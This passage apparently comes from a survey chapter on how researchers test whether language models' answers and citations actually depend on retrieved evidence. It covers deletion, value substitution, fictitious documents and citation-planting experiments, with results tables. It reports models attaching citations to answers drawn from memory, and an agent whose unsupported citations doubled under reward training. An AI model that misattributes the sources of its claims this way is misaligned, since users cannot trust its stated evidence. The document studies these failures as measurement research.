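$$\text{IS} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}, \qquad \text{ER} = 1 - \frac{a_4}{a_0}, \qquad \text{IO} = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r=1}^{4} a_r$$

Immediate sensitivity (IS) is the share of accuracy lost after the first deletion. End-state retention (ER), despite its name, is the share lost by the end. Ideal offset (IO) is high if accuracy stays low across all four rounds. The results below, in percent, are for FEVER, a set of claims that people checked against Wikipedia.

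| Model | Accuracy before deletion | IS | ER | IO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
| Llama with ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama with REAL | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

The unmodified Llama model's accuracy fell from 83% to about 47% after the first deletion and about 27% after the fourth. Deng and colleagues attribute the persistence of such verdicts to parametric memory, but acknowledge that leftover evidence could explain some of it. Repeated deletion helps to separate the two explanations because it can remove the remaining copies of a fact from the evidence but not from the model's memory. Gemini kept a quarter of its accuracy after the first round and almost none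 by the fourth, which looks more like reliance on leftover evidence, while Llama's remaining 27% looks more like memory.

REAL, short for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning, trains a model on each claim $c$ twice. With the full set of sentences $S$, the model must give the correct label $l^*$ and evidence $E^*$. With the evidence deleted, it must answer "not enough information" (NEI) and cite nothing. The training loss is

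$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(l^*, E^* \mid c, S) - \log P_\theta(\text{NEI}, \varnothing \mid c, S \setminus E^*)$$

The second half of the training would train the model incorrectly if the shortened document still contained evidence. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other language models look for supporting sentences that the annotators had missed, and added those that a majority found.

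Ordinary fine-tuning made the model slightly more accurate than REAL did, but the resulting model was still right about 86% of the time after the sentences it had cited were removed. This is partly because its training included no cases where it should have abstained, although a model that was only guessing would be unlikely to be right so often. The effect of REAL carried over to claims about science, climate and COVID-19, where immediate sensitivity was above 92% without further training. However, the model trained with REAL was sometimes less accurate than the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, for example on the climate claims (74.9% against 84.5%).

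REAL trains a model on a task very similar to the test it then passes. A high score shows that the model has learned to abstain when it can't find a supporting sentence. When it does find one, it might still take its verdict from memory, just as the model that says "Berlin" does when the prompt contains any passage. Deng and colleagues also compared the models' internal states. As evidence was removed, the unmodified Llama's states generally moved further than the REAL model's towards the state produced by the claim alone. But a prompt that has lost its evidence also resembles one that never had any, so this movement needn't mean that the model had started answering from memory.

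### Search and research assistants

An assistant that runs its own searches may find the same fact by several routes, so a tester has to block all of them. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from a research group's own collection of papers. To test it, the developers made a second version of the collection without the 49 papers that a set of 50 questions depended on. They asked each question with both versions, expecting the assistant to answer with the full collection and abstain with the reduced one. The test was invalid for a time because they had added a separate index of text excerpts that still included the removed papers. They also had to switch off web access because the papers were still online.

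The developers tested the assistant's main language model on 199 biology questions. Without any documents, it answered 38.7% correctly. When they pasted in the five documents that a search ranked highest, accuracy fell to 21.1%, and the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from 4.0% to 49.8%. Documents without the answer seem to have discouraged the model from giving answers it could otherwise have recalled or guessed. The full assistant, which can search repeatedly and read further, answered 87.4% correctly.

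*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a larger effect of this kind in six recent models that worked as search agents. The researchers took a searchable collection and removed every document that supported the correct answers, leaving only irrelevant documents and misleading near-matches. On average, the models found the right answer at least once in four attempts on 26.1% of questions with no search tool, but on only 6.2% when they searched this collection. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

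Comparing only the full collection with the reduced one would therefore overestimate how much the answers depended on the evidence, because the models could have given some of the lost answers from memory if the remaining documents had not misled them. The 0.30 in the Berlin example also depends on what replaces the evidence. A tester might measure it with an empty prompt, an article about tulips or a passage about Munich, and get a different figure each time.

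### Controls for the side effects of deletion

Deleting a passage shortens the prompt, moves later passages forward and can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. The new prompt may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the answer may change because the text is odd rather than because a fact is missing.

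Yuan and colleagues covered passages on page images with grey boxes instead of deleting them, which kept the layout the same. But a visible gap may prompt the model to abstain, so they also covered random lines of the same total area. This changed only 3.7% to 10.1% of the answers. In another test, they covered random blocks of unrelated text in addition to the marked evidence. The share of correct answers that stayed correct changed by less than five percentage points, so the amount of text covered did not explain why answers failed.

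Replacing the evidence with an unrelated passage of similar length also controls for length and position. However, the experiments with search agents show that the replacement can be a distraction, so it is safer to report results for both an empty prompt and irrelevant passages.

Edits that preserve meaning can show whether a model reacts to any change to its prompt. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reports that an agent trained to seek evidence responded correctly to 92.2% of paraphrases, which should not change the answer, and to 69.4% of edits that changed the meaning, including deletions. The agent thus failed to react to lost or altered information more often than it overreacted to new wording. In one deletion it handled correctly, the researchers removed the sentence giving the birthplace of a museum's founder, and the agent replied that the evidence identified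 the founder but did not include her birthplace.

A model's answers vary somewhat even when its input is unchanged. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given identical inputs twice, its answers switched between right and wrong on 3% of Yuan and colleagues' comparison questions. In MuninAI's tests, two identical runs of a model without documents differed by 3.5 percentage points. A tester who has the model answer again after each deletion needs such repeated runs to know how large a change must be before it can be attributed to the deletion.

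Copies of the evidence that the tester overlooks are harder to control for. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic detector that finds other places where a document states the same fact. For each of three models, covering everything the detector found had 78% of the effect of covering every annotated copy. But even after a reviewer corrected the annotations, the detector found only 55% of the pages with copies. An answer that stays the same after the cited evidence is deleted may therefore be based on a copy that neither the tester nor the software found.

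### Which conditions removal can test

Removal mainly tests Dependence, and it works best when the tester deletes every copy of a fact that the model is unlikely to know already. If the answer then disappears, and equally large deletions elsewhere do not change it, the answer depended on that fact. If the answer survives, the model may have relied on memory all along, or it may have used the cited passage at first and turned to memory only after the deletion. Repeating the test on other questions and subjects, as Deng and colleagues did, gives some evidence of Generality. Removal cannot test Route, because the tester sees only the model's input and output.

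Removal can test part of the Content condition if the deletions are small enough. Deleting the whole of passage 1 changes the answer in all three of the deviant cases about Berlin, but more careful deletions expose each of them:

- If the passage only triggers recall, the model will still answer "Berlin" when the tester deletes just the word "Berlin" from it.
- If the model answers because some passage is present, it will still answer "Berlin" when the tester replaces the passage with an article about tulips.
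- If the model looks for the largest city, it will lose the answer when the tester deletes "which is also the country's largest city", even though the sentence still names the capital.

The tester has to suspect a particular failure to know what to delete. Small deletions also leave broken sentences, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite predicted the effects of deleting single words less well than those of deleting whole sentences. Even a perfect set of deletions tests only half of the Content condition. It can show that the model stops saying "Berlin" when the passage no longer names Berlin as the capital, but not that the model would say "Bonn" if the passage named Bonn.

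## Changing what the evidence says

A tester can check whether a model's answer depends on a passage by editing the passage and asking the question again. In value substitution, the tester replaces a fact throughout the supplied passages with a false variant, such as Bonn as the name of the capital. The passages still fully answer the question, but they now disagree with what the model may have learned in training. If the model gives the new value, it almost certainly got it from the passages, but if it repeats the old value, it got it from somewhere else, most likely its memory.

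### Swapping one answer for another

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

They automated such edits. A program picked out questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaced that answer wherever it occurred in the passage. The replacement was usually an answer of the same type to another question. Longpre and colleagues considered only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. They counted how often it now gave the original answer (a share $p_o$) and how often it gave the substitute (a share $p_s$), and defined the memorisation ratio as

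$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The ratio is 0% for a model that always follows the passage and 100% for one that always answers from memory. On questions that appeared in the training data, or whose answers did, it rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

The ratio leaves out the many answers that matched neither value. For example, when an altered passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". It also gave a wrong answer at least 15% of the time when the edit only replaced a name with another name for the same thing, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter". Some of an edit's effect on the answer therefore comes from the oddness of the edited text.

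The ratio depends heavily on how the model was trained. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, it fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions whose answers also occurred in training. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a model trained with several passages per question had ratios below 3.6% on one set of questions and below 8.5% on another.

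*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied the size of the false change. It used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and multiplied many of the numbers in the documents by factors from 0.1 to 10. On questions a model had answered correctly without a document, GPT-4o adopted a wrong document's value 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Models adopted false values less often when the values were further from the truth, and more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer.

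### Cited answers that come from memory

In November 2026, Abbas and colleagues applied value substitution to answers with citations. They tested six open models on 800 factual questions from a benchmark called ASQA, with five retrieved passages for each question. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the question and cites passages.
2. A program finds a number, such as a year, that occurs in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
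3. The program replaces that number throughout the passages, titles included. By default it moves a year by 18 to 40 years.
4. The model answers again. The claim counts as contextual if the model gives the false number, and as parametric (from memory) if it gives the original one.

For example, the altered passages for one question dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that the empire began in 1037, but cited two of those passages. On another question, it followed the altered passages and wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967.

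Between 19% and 24% of cases got no label because the answer contained neither number. The table shows the results for the rest and how often each kind of claim had a citation.

| Model | Claims with a label | From memory | Memory-based claims with a citation | Passage-based claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
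| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their memory-based claims, about the same as for passage-based claims. A citation is therefore almost no help in determining where the number came from. The two smallest models often wrote no citation at all.

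Larger Qwen models relied on memory more, although the evidence comes mainly from the gap between the two smallest models and the largest. The differences between the 3B, 7B and 14B models are within the margin of error. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama relied on memory nearly twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size. Adding four example answers to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 5.4% to 12.6%, but increasing the number of retrieved passages from one to ten hardly changed it.

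The size of the false change had a larger effect:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

#### The passage-title error

Substitution, like deletion, can fail if a copy of the fact is overlooked. An earlier version of the procedure changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then say "2029" in the body, and a model that took "2016" from the title would be wrongly counted as answering from memory. Abbas and colleagues discovered the error when human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them for this reason. After they corrected it, the measured rate of answering from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for the 1.5B model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On two other sets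 of questions, it fell from 14.7% to 4.5% and from 16.2% to 2.4%.

#### A model that noticed the change

The largest Qwen model often reported the false number with an objection. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that date but added that "this could be an error in the provided information". Its answers included both numbers and an objection to the source in 140 cases, or 25.7% of its records. This happened five times with Llama, once with Qwen2.5-7B and never with the smaller models. Objections rose from 43 cases with the smallest changes to the dates to 193 with the largest.

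Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual because they assert the passage's number. Leaving them out would raise the 14B model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. A two-value label doesn't describe these answers well, since the model used the passage for the number and its memory for the objection. Three annotators judged 120 of this model's answers, and their majority verdict matched 82.8% of the labels. Most of the mismatches were answers that followed the passage while objecting to it, which the annotators tended to attribute to memory.

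### Looking for memory without editing the passages

Value substitution requires false passages and generating a second answer, so it is awkward to use on a working system. Abbas and colleagues therefore tried ten methods that score a claim without regenerating the answer, and compared the scores with the labels from the substitution test.

They compared the methods by AUROC, which stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If a higher score $s$ means that a claim is more likely to come from memory, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen memory-based claim scores higher than a randomly chosen passage-based one, with ties counting as half:

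$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{memory}} > s_{\text{passage}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{memory}} = s_{\text{passage}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The averages for the six models were:

| Method | What it measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | How far the passages change the model's probabilities at the disputed number | 0.789 |
| Change in entropy | How far the passages change its uncertainty at that number | 0.788 |
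| ConSens | How far the passages change the likelihood of the whole sentence | 0.699 |
| Sufficiency | Whether the cited text is enough to produce the claim | 0.674 |
| Sentence likelihood | Another contrast over the whole sentence, with and without passages | 0.669 |
| Leave-one-out, summed | Total effect of deleting each passage in turn | 0.615 |
| Leave-one-out, maximum | Largest effect of deleting one passage | 0.613 |
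| Necessity | Whether the claim becomes less likely without the cited text | 0.594 |
| Entailment | Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.514 |
| TrustMargin | Margins between likelihoods | 0.462 |

The two best methods look only at the token where the model writes the disputed number. One of them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

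If a model has memorized when the Seljuk Empire began, its uncertainty $H$ about the date is already fairly low before it sees any passages, so they reduce $H$ only a little. Otherwise $H$ starts high and the passages reduce it a lot. A small reduction therefore suggests that the model is answering from memory. Averaging over a whole sentence weakens this signal because most of the words have nothing to do with the date.

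Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models. ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, the only model Abbas and colleagues tested it on. They suggest that deleting a passage removes support from every possible answer without forcing the model to choose between two of them. They wrote their own versions of the other published methods, none of which was designed for this task.

#### Why entailment did so badly

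Abbas and colleagues attribute the entailment classifier's failure to models choosing citations that fit their answers. That is a good argument about ordinary citations, but it doesn't explain this result, because the classifier read the altered passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 memory-based claims cited a passage containing the number in the claim, while 96.5% of the passage-based claims with citations did. Comparing the numbers could have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

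The classifier missed the contradiction, and on average gave the memory-based claims slightly higher scores (0.33 against 0.21). Three other classifiers did little better. The experiment shows that these classifiers are poor at noticing a changed number. The unaltered Berlin case is still the better reason to think that support checks can't detect post-rationalisation, because the claim and the passage are the same however the model reached its answer.

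#### Knowing a fact and using it

The best methods predict the labels fairly well, but they seem to do so by measuring what the model already knew. Abbas and colleagues divided Qwen2.5-7B's claims by whether the model could produce the number without any passages. The memory label applied to 13.2% of the 220 claims where it could, and to 2.9% of the 205 where it could not. But the model still followed the altered passage for 191 of the 220 known facts. Among the known facts alone, the AUROC of the change in entropy fell from 0.776 to 0.651.

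The difference is also hard to see once the passages are in the prompt. In five of the six models, certainty about the number then predicted the label no better than chance, presumably because a model is about as certain of a date it has just read as of one it remembers. The sixth and smallest model had only six memory-based claims, too few to support a conclusion.

The reported scores also depend on knowing which number is in dispute. Scoring every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and taking the most suspicious one lowered AUROC from 0.760 to 0.668.

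#### When a warning is worth giving

A system could use such a score to flag citations that probably misstate where the answer came from. Suppose that a false flag costs 1, that missing a memory-based claim costs $c$, and that a share $p$ of the flags are correct (the precision). Each flag then brings an average gain of

$$pc - (1-p) = p(1+c) - 1$$

This is positive only if $p > 1/(1+c)$. If the two errors are equally bad, more than half of the flags must be correct, but the highest precision Abbas and colleagues found was 0.45.

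Because memory-based claims are rare, a detector can be much better than guessing and still have low precision. Suppose that 82 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and that a detector flags 60% of those and 15% of the others. It will flag about 49 memory-based claims and 138 sound ones, for a precision of 26%.

A false flag may do less harm than a missed memory-based claim, since it only leads the reader to check a good citation. If a miss is three times as bad, flagging reduces total harm when its precision exceeds 0.25. With that weighting, flagging reduced total harm by 32.1% for the 14B model and 7.4% for the 1.5B model, but by less than 3% for the others.

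### From the altered passage to the original one

All these scores assume that the substitution test gives the right label. The test shows what a model does when the passages contradict its memory, but a user wants to know where the original answer came from, when the two agreed. The inference from one case to the other fails for some quite ordinary ways of answering:

| How the model answers | Source of the original answer | Result of the test |
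|---|---|---|
| It takes the value from the passage | Passage | Passage |
| It recalls the value | Memory | Memory |
| It recalls the value, but defers to a passage that disagrees | Memory | Passage |
| It takes the value from the passage, unless the value is implausible | Passage | Memory |

If a model recalls the value from memory but follows a passage that contradicts it, it would have given the same answer without the original passage. There is some evidence that models do this. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models checking claims often shifted towards the supplied text when it conflicted with their memory. They relied on memory more often for common-sense questions, where there were fewer conflicts.

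A dose question in Wu and colleagues' experiment illustrates the opposite error. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for a certain use. When given a document that listed 30 mg, it answered 30, so it evidently used the document. When the figure in the document was changed to 300 mg, it went back to 20. A tester who saw only that last answer might conclude that the model ignored documents, when it had only rejected an absurd dose. People also stop relying on a source when it is obviously wrong, such as a kitchen clock that shows midnight at lunchtime.

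Abbas and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B's memory rate was 4.6% when they moved the dates slightly and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. The source of the original answers can't depend on which false dates the researchers chose afterwards, so at least one of these rates is a wrong estimate of how often the model answered from memory. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test is better described as a measure of "resistance to contradicting evidence", and consider the smallest changes the best approximation to where the answers came from. But a small change is also the easiest for a model to accept when it had answered from memory, so choosing plausible values makes the test less likely to count evidence-based answers as memory, but risks counting more answers from memory as evidence-based.

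The two errors can be put into an equation. Suppose for simplicity that each original answer has a single source. Let $m$ be the share that came from memory, $a$ the share of those that give way to the false passage, and $b$ the share of passage-based answers that resist it. The test then reports a memory rate of

$$r = m(1-a) + (1-m)b$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, $r$ is 8.2%. The true share of answers from memory would be 41% if 80% of the memory-based answers gave way and none of the passage-based answers resisted. It would be zero if every answer was based on the passage and 8.2% of them resisted. The test doesn't measure $a$ or $b$, so it can't show which share is closer to the truth.

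The simplifying assumption that an answer comes from either memory or the context may also be false. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) reports that supplying the full context strongly activated both remembered and contextual knowledge in the models, with no sign that one simply suppressed the other. The original answer may therefore have had both causes.

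There is also direct evidence that a conflict changes a model's internal processing. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), Zhao, Du and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of Llama3-8B. From the middle layers, before the model had written anything, the classifier detected with about 90% accuracy whether the passage contradicted the model's memory. It may have been responding to unusual wording in the edited text, but either way the model was in a different state from the one that produced the original answer. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) found that models rarely moved away from the answer supported by the documents in a set of real search results, although they did so in artificial tests.

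Value substitution is still good evidence of what a model can do with a passage. A model that gives the new value for hundreds of different facts meets much of the Content condition, despite competing memories of the old values. But replacing a value throughout the text won't catch the model that looks for the largest city instead of the capital. To catch it, the tester would have to edit the passage so that Bonn is the capital and Berlin is still the largest city.

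### Replacing everything the model might recognise

A tester can avoid the conflict by inventing the whole subject, so that the model has no stored answer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemoReason*, using 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and 12 questions about each. They replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with fictitious ones, and made ten versions of each document. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if a text reported fourteen casualties, with nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

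All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on the fictitious versions of questions that required reasoning and had answers that changed with the names and numbers. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. Yet when a model got a fictitious version wrong, it rarely gave the answer from the real document. Familiar material seems to help models reason about a text even when they don't recall the answer.

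This complicates the distinction between answering from the passage and answering from memory. A model may take all the facts it needs from a passage about the Apollo programme, but combine them correctly partly because of what it learned about the programme in training. The passage is still a basis for the answer, just as an expert can base a belief on an X-ray that a beginner couldn't read. The fictitious version measures how well the model performs with the passage alone, which may underestimate how well it uses passages on familiar subjects.

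### Stronger and weaker evidence

Evidence can also change in quality while pointing to the same answer. Someone who bases a belief on a report should usually be more confident if the report comes from a careful experiment than if it comes from an anonymous post. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether language models follow this pattern, using the Bayesian theory that treats degrees of belief as probabilities. If $H$ is an answer, $E$ some evidence and $\theta$ the background knowledge, the theory requires that

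- $P(H \mid E, \theta) > P(H \mid \theta)$ if the evidence confirms the answer;
- $P(H \mid E, \theta) = P(H \mid \theta)$ if the evidence is irrelevant;
- $P(H \mid E', \theta) > P(H \mid E'', \theta)$ if $E'$ confirms the answer more strongly than $E''$.

They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions on science, trivia and school mathematics, with different kinds of evidence. "Coincidental" evidence reached the right answer by guesswork, vague memory or bad reasoning. They measured confidence by asking the model for a number, by reading the probability of its answer's tokens, and by sampling several answers to see how often they agreed. The results for GPT-4o on science questions include:

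| Evidence | Stated confidence | Token probability | Accuracy when stating confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.621 | 73.0% |
| Sound explanation | 0.986 | 0.799 | 91.5% |
| Coincidental | 0.902 | 0.833 | 88.0% |
| Irrelevant | 0.861 | 0.565 | 70.0% |
| Conflicting | 0.875 | 0.653 | 67.5% |

Sound explanations raised confidence on every measure, as the theory requires. But GPT-4o's token probabilities were at least as high for answers that came from a guess as for answers with a proper explanation. Conflicting evidence had inconsistent effects. On the mathematics problems, it cut GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 7.8% to 2.3% but raised the model's stated confidence from 0.74 to 0.93.

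Irrelevant evidence tended to lower confidence, which Kim and colleagues count as a departure from the theory. But their prompt asked for the probability that the guess was correct "based on the given evidence", so a model that gives a lower number when the evidence is useless may be following that instruction.

In another experiment, both versions of the evidence contained the right answer, but one was stronger because it came from a more authoritative source, was more detailed or more recent, or described a controlled experiment instead of a casual observation. Stated confidence (p = 0.015) and agreement between sampled answers (p = 0.038) were significantly higher for the stronger evidence. Token probability did not differ significantly (p = 0.758), nor did accuracy on any of the three measures. These tests compared a few averages, not individual answers, so they could easily have missed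 a modest effect.

Stated confidence rose while token probability stayed the same, and this difference matters for deciding what the model responded to. Phrases such as "a leading journal" may prompt a model to state higher confidence without affecting how it chose its answer. A model that copies the answer from any text containing it would produce the same pattern.

The results suggest that tests of the Generality condition should vary the quality of the evidence as well as the subject. A model might pass value substitution on a hundred countries and a hundred drugs because it repeats whatever is in the passage, including a guess. Its answers would depend on the content of the passages, but there would be little sign that it represented the passages as *supporting* the answers, as Ye's theory would require. Both models are old, and newer ones may weigh their sources better. The 14B model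 that flagged false dates was at least sensitive to whether a passage was plausible, although it usually repeated the date anyway.

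## Moving the answer's words to another passage

Value substitution shows where a model gets its answer when the passages contradict its memory. It doesn't show how the model chooses which passage to cite. A model might read "Berlin" in passage 1 and then place the citation marker by some separate method, such as looking for a passage with similar words. The planting test examines that choice in three steps:

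1. The model answers a question and cites a passage.
2. The tester copies a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for that claim.
3. The model answers again, and the tester checks whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

The passage that the model first cited stays in the prompt, and the words copied into the other passage are usually too few to state the claim. If the model cites passages for their content, it should still cite the original passage.

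In one example where the citation changed, Khan and Bhuyan asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage about Ledger that mentions the role. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of another passage, the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

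### The first experiment

Wallat and colleagues introduced the test in 2024. They reasoned that if a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text shouldn't change it as long as the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations. It attaches citations to short phrases, such as "Emperor Penguin". They copied one of these phrases into another passage and counted how often the model then cited that passage for the phrase:

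| Passage that received the phrase | Cited after planting |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Changing the prompt sometimes changed the answer, and the original phrase recurred in only 63% to 70% of cases. The 12% is 116 of the 936 answers that repeated the phrase, out of 1,344 questions. Leaving out the other answers makes sense because a citation for a phrase can't move if the phrase is no longer in the answer. But if the 57% also leaves them out, counting them as cases where the citation didn't move would lower it to 36% to 40%.

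Command R+ can also cite several passages for one phrase, so in some of these cases it may have added the planted passage to its original citation instead of replacing it.

### A control without planting

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on the smaller Qwen model, with five passages per question. They told the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so it could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original one. From each cited sentence, they copied the four consecutive words with the most characters. They then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the old one and checked whether it cited the altered passage.

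The count also included answers that did not repeat the four words. Even when nothing had been planted, the model repeated those words in 60% to 74% of answers because it had written them before.

Their main addition was a control, in which they ran the same test without the planted words. The effect of planting is the difference

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{not planted})$$

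The second term depends on which passage receives the words:

- *A relevant passage that the model didn't cite.* The control is 0 by construction. Deleting the four words restores the original prompt exactly, and the model always chose the most probable next token, so it would repeat its original answer. They had picked the passage because that answer didn't cite it.
- *A passage that the model cited for another sentence.* The control is 100% if the tester counts a citation anywhere in the answer, because the model was already citing the passage.
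- *A passage from a different question.* Here the tester swaps in a new passage as well as planting words, so the control needs a separate run. Without the planted words, the Qwen model and three search agents trained from it cited the new passage in 17 of 7,625 cases between them, or 0.2%.

A raw citation rate can be misleading without a control. On one dataset, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 58 of 69 cases, but without planting it cited the passage in all 69. The difference is negative, and with a control rate of 100% it could not have been positive. Counting only citations for the claim in question reduces the control rate to zero, apart from one case in 623 on another dataset.

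With that stricter count, the effects of planting for the Qwen model, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | Relevant, uncited passage | Passage from another question | Passage cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | 10.6 |

The first column is the main result. Its 95% confidence intervals are 10.4 to 17.8, 6.2 to 12.0, 11.8 to 18.2 and 1.8 to 3.9. Khan and Bhuyan give the rate for the first three datasets, which use Wikipedia passages, as about one citation in seven, but pooling their counts gives 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and they couldn't tell which of these differences explains its low rate. Except on RAGTruth, the last column is based on few questions.

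The second column is lower than the first on every dataset, and Wallat and colleagues found a much larger gap of the same kind. If the models had only matched words, the relevance of the rest of the passage shouldn't have mattered. The models seem to respond both to shared words and to the subject of the passage.

It is harder to explain why Command R+ moved its citations so much more often than Qwen. Leaving out answers that lost the phrase doesn't explain the gap, since even Command R+'s 36% is far above Qwen's 14%. The gap could come from the models, the copied phrases or the number of citations allowed per claim, all of which differed.

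### Search agents trained on correct answers

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rewarded only final answers that exactly matched a reference answer. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewarded overlap with the reference answer and gave a small reward for a wrong answer in the right format.

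*R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also rewards the quality of the evidence. The agent writes out the evidence it has found, a second model answers from that text, and the agent receives a higher reward if that answer is right.

Khan and Bhuyan tested a version of each agent trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they could compare each with the model it started from. The table gives the percentage of claims whose citation moved to a relevant passage that the model had not cited before:

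| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any dataset. R-Search had a higher rate than the base model on all four, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8, p = 0.002). That p-value is corrected for comparing three agents but not for testing four datasets. Multiplying it by four gives 0.008, so testing several datasets is unlikely to explain the result. However, the RAGTruth difference was not significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in passages from other questions or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

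The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, which is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions. On RAGTruth, the base model's rate was only 2.9%, so it couldn't have fallen by seven points. The results make a large improvement unlikely, but training could have cut the rate by a third without the experiment detecting it.

Khan and Bhuyan also switched off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages. This stopped differences in searching from affecting the comparison, but it put the agents in an unfamiliar situation. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The test covers only the questions each model answered in the required format. It also cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from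 the effect of any further training on search tasks.

None of the three agents' training prompts asked for citation markers. Search-R1's prompt, for example, asked for a bare answer between two tags. Training therefore had no citations to reward or penalise, so it isn't surprising that the base model's habits survived.

#### When the model cites during training

Training only for correct answers may do more harm when the model writes citations during training. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical agent that had to cite its searches in a summary of its evidence. They first trained it on examples with well-supported claims, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with citations that did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

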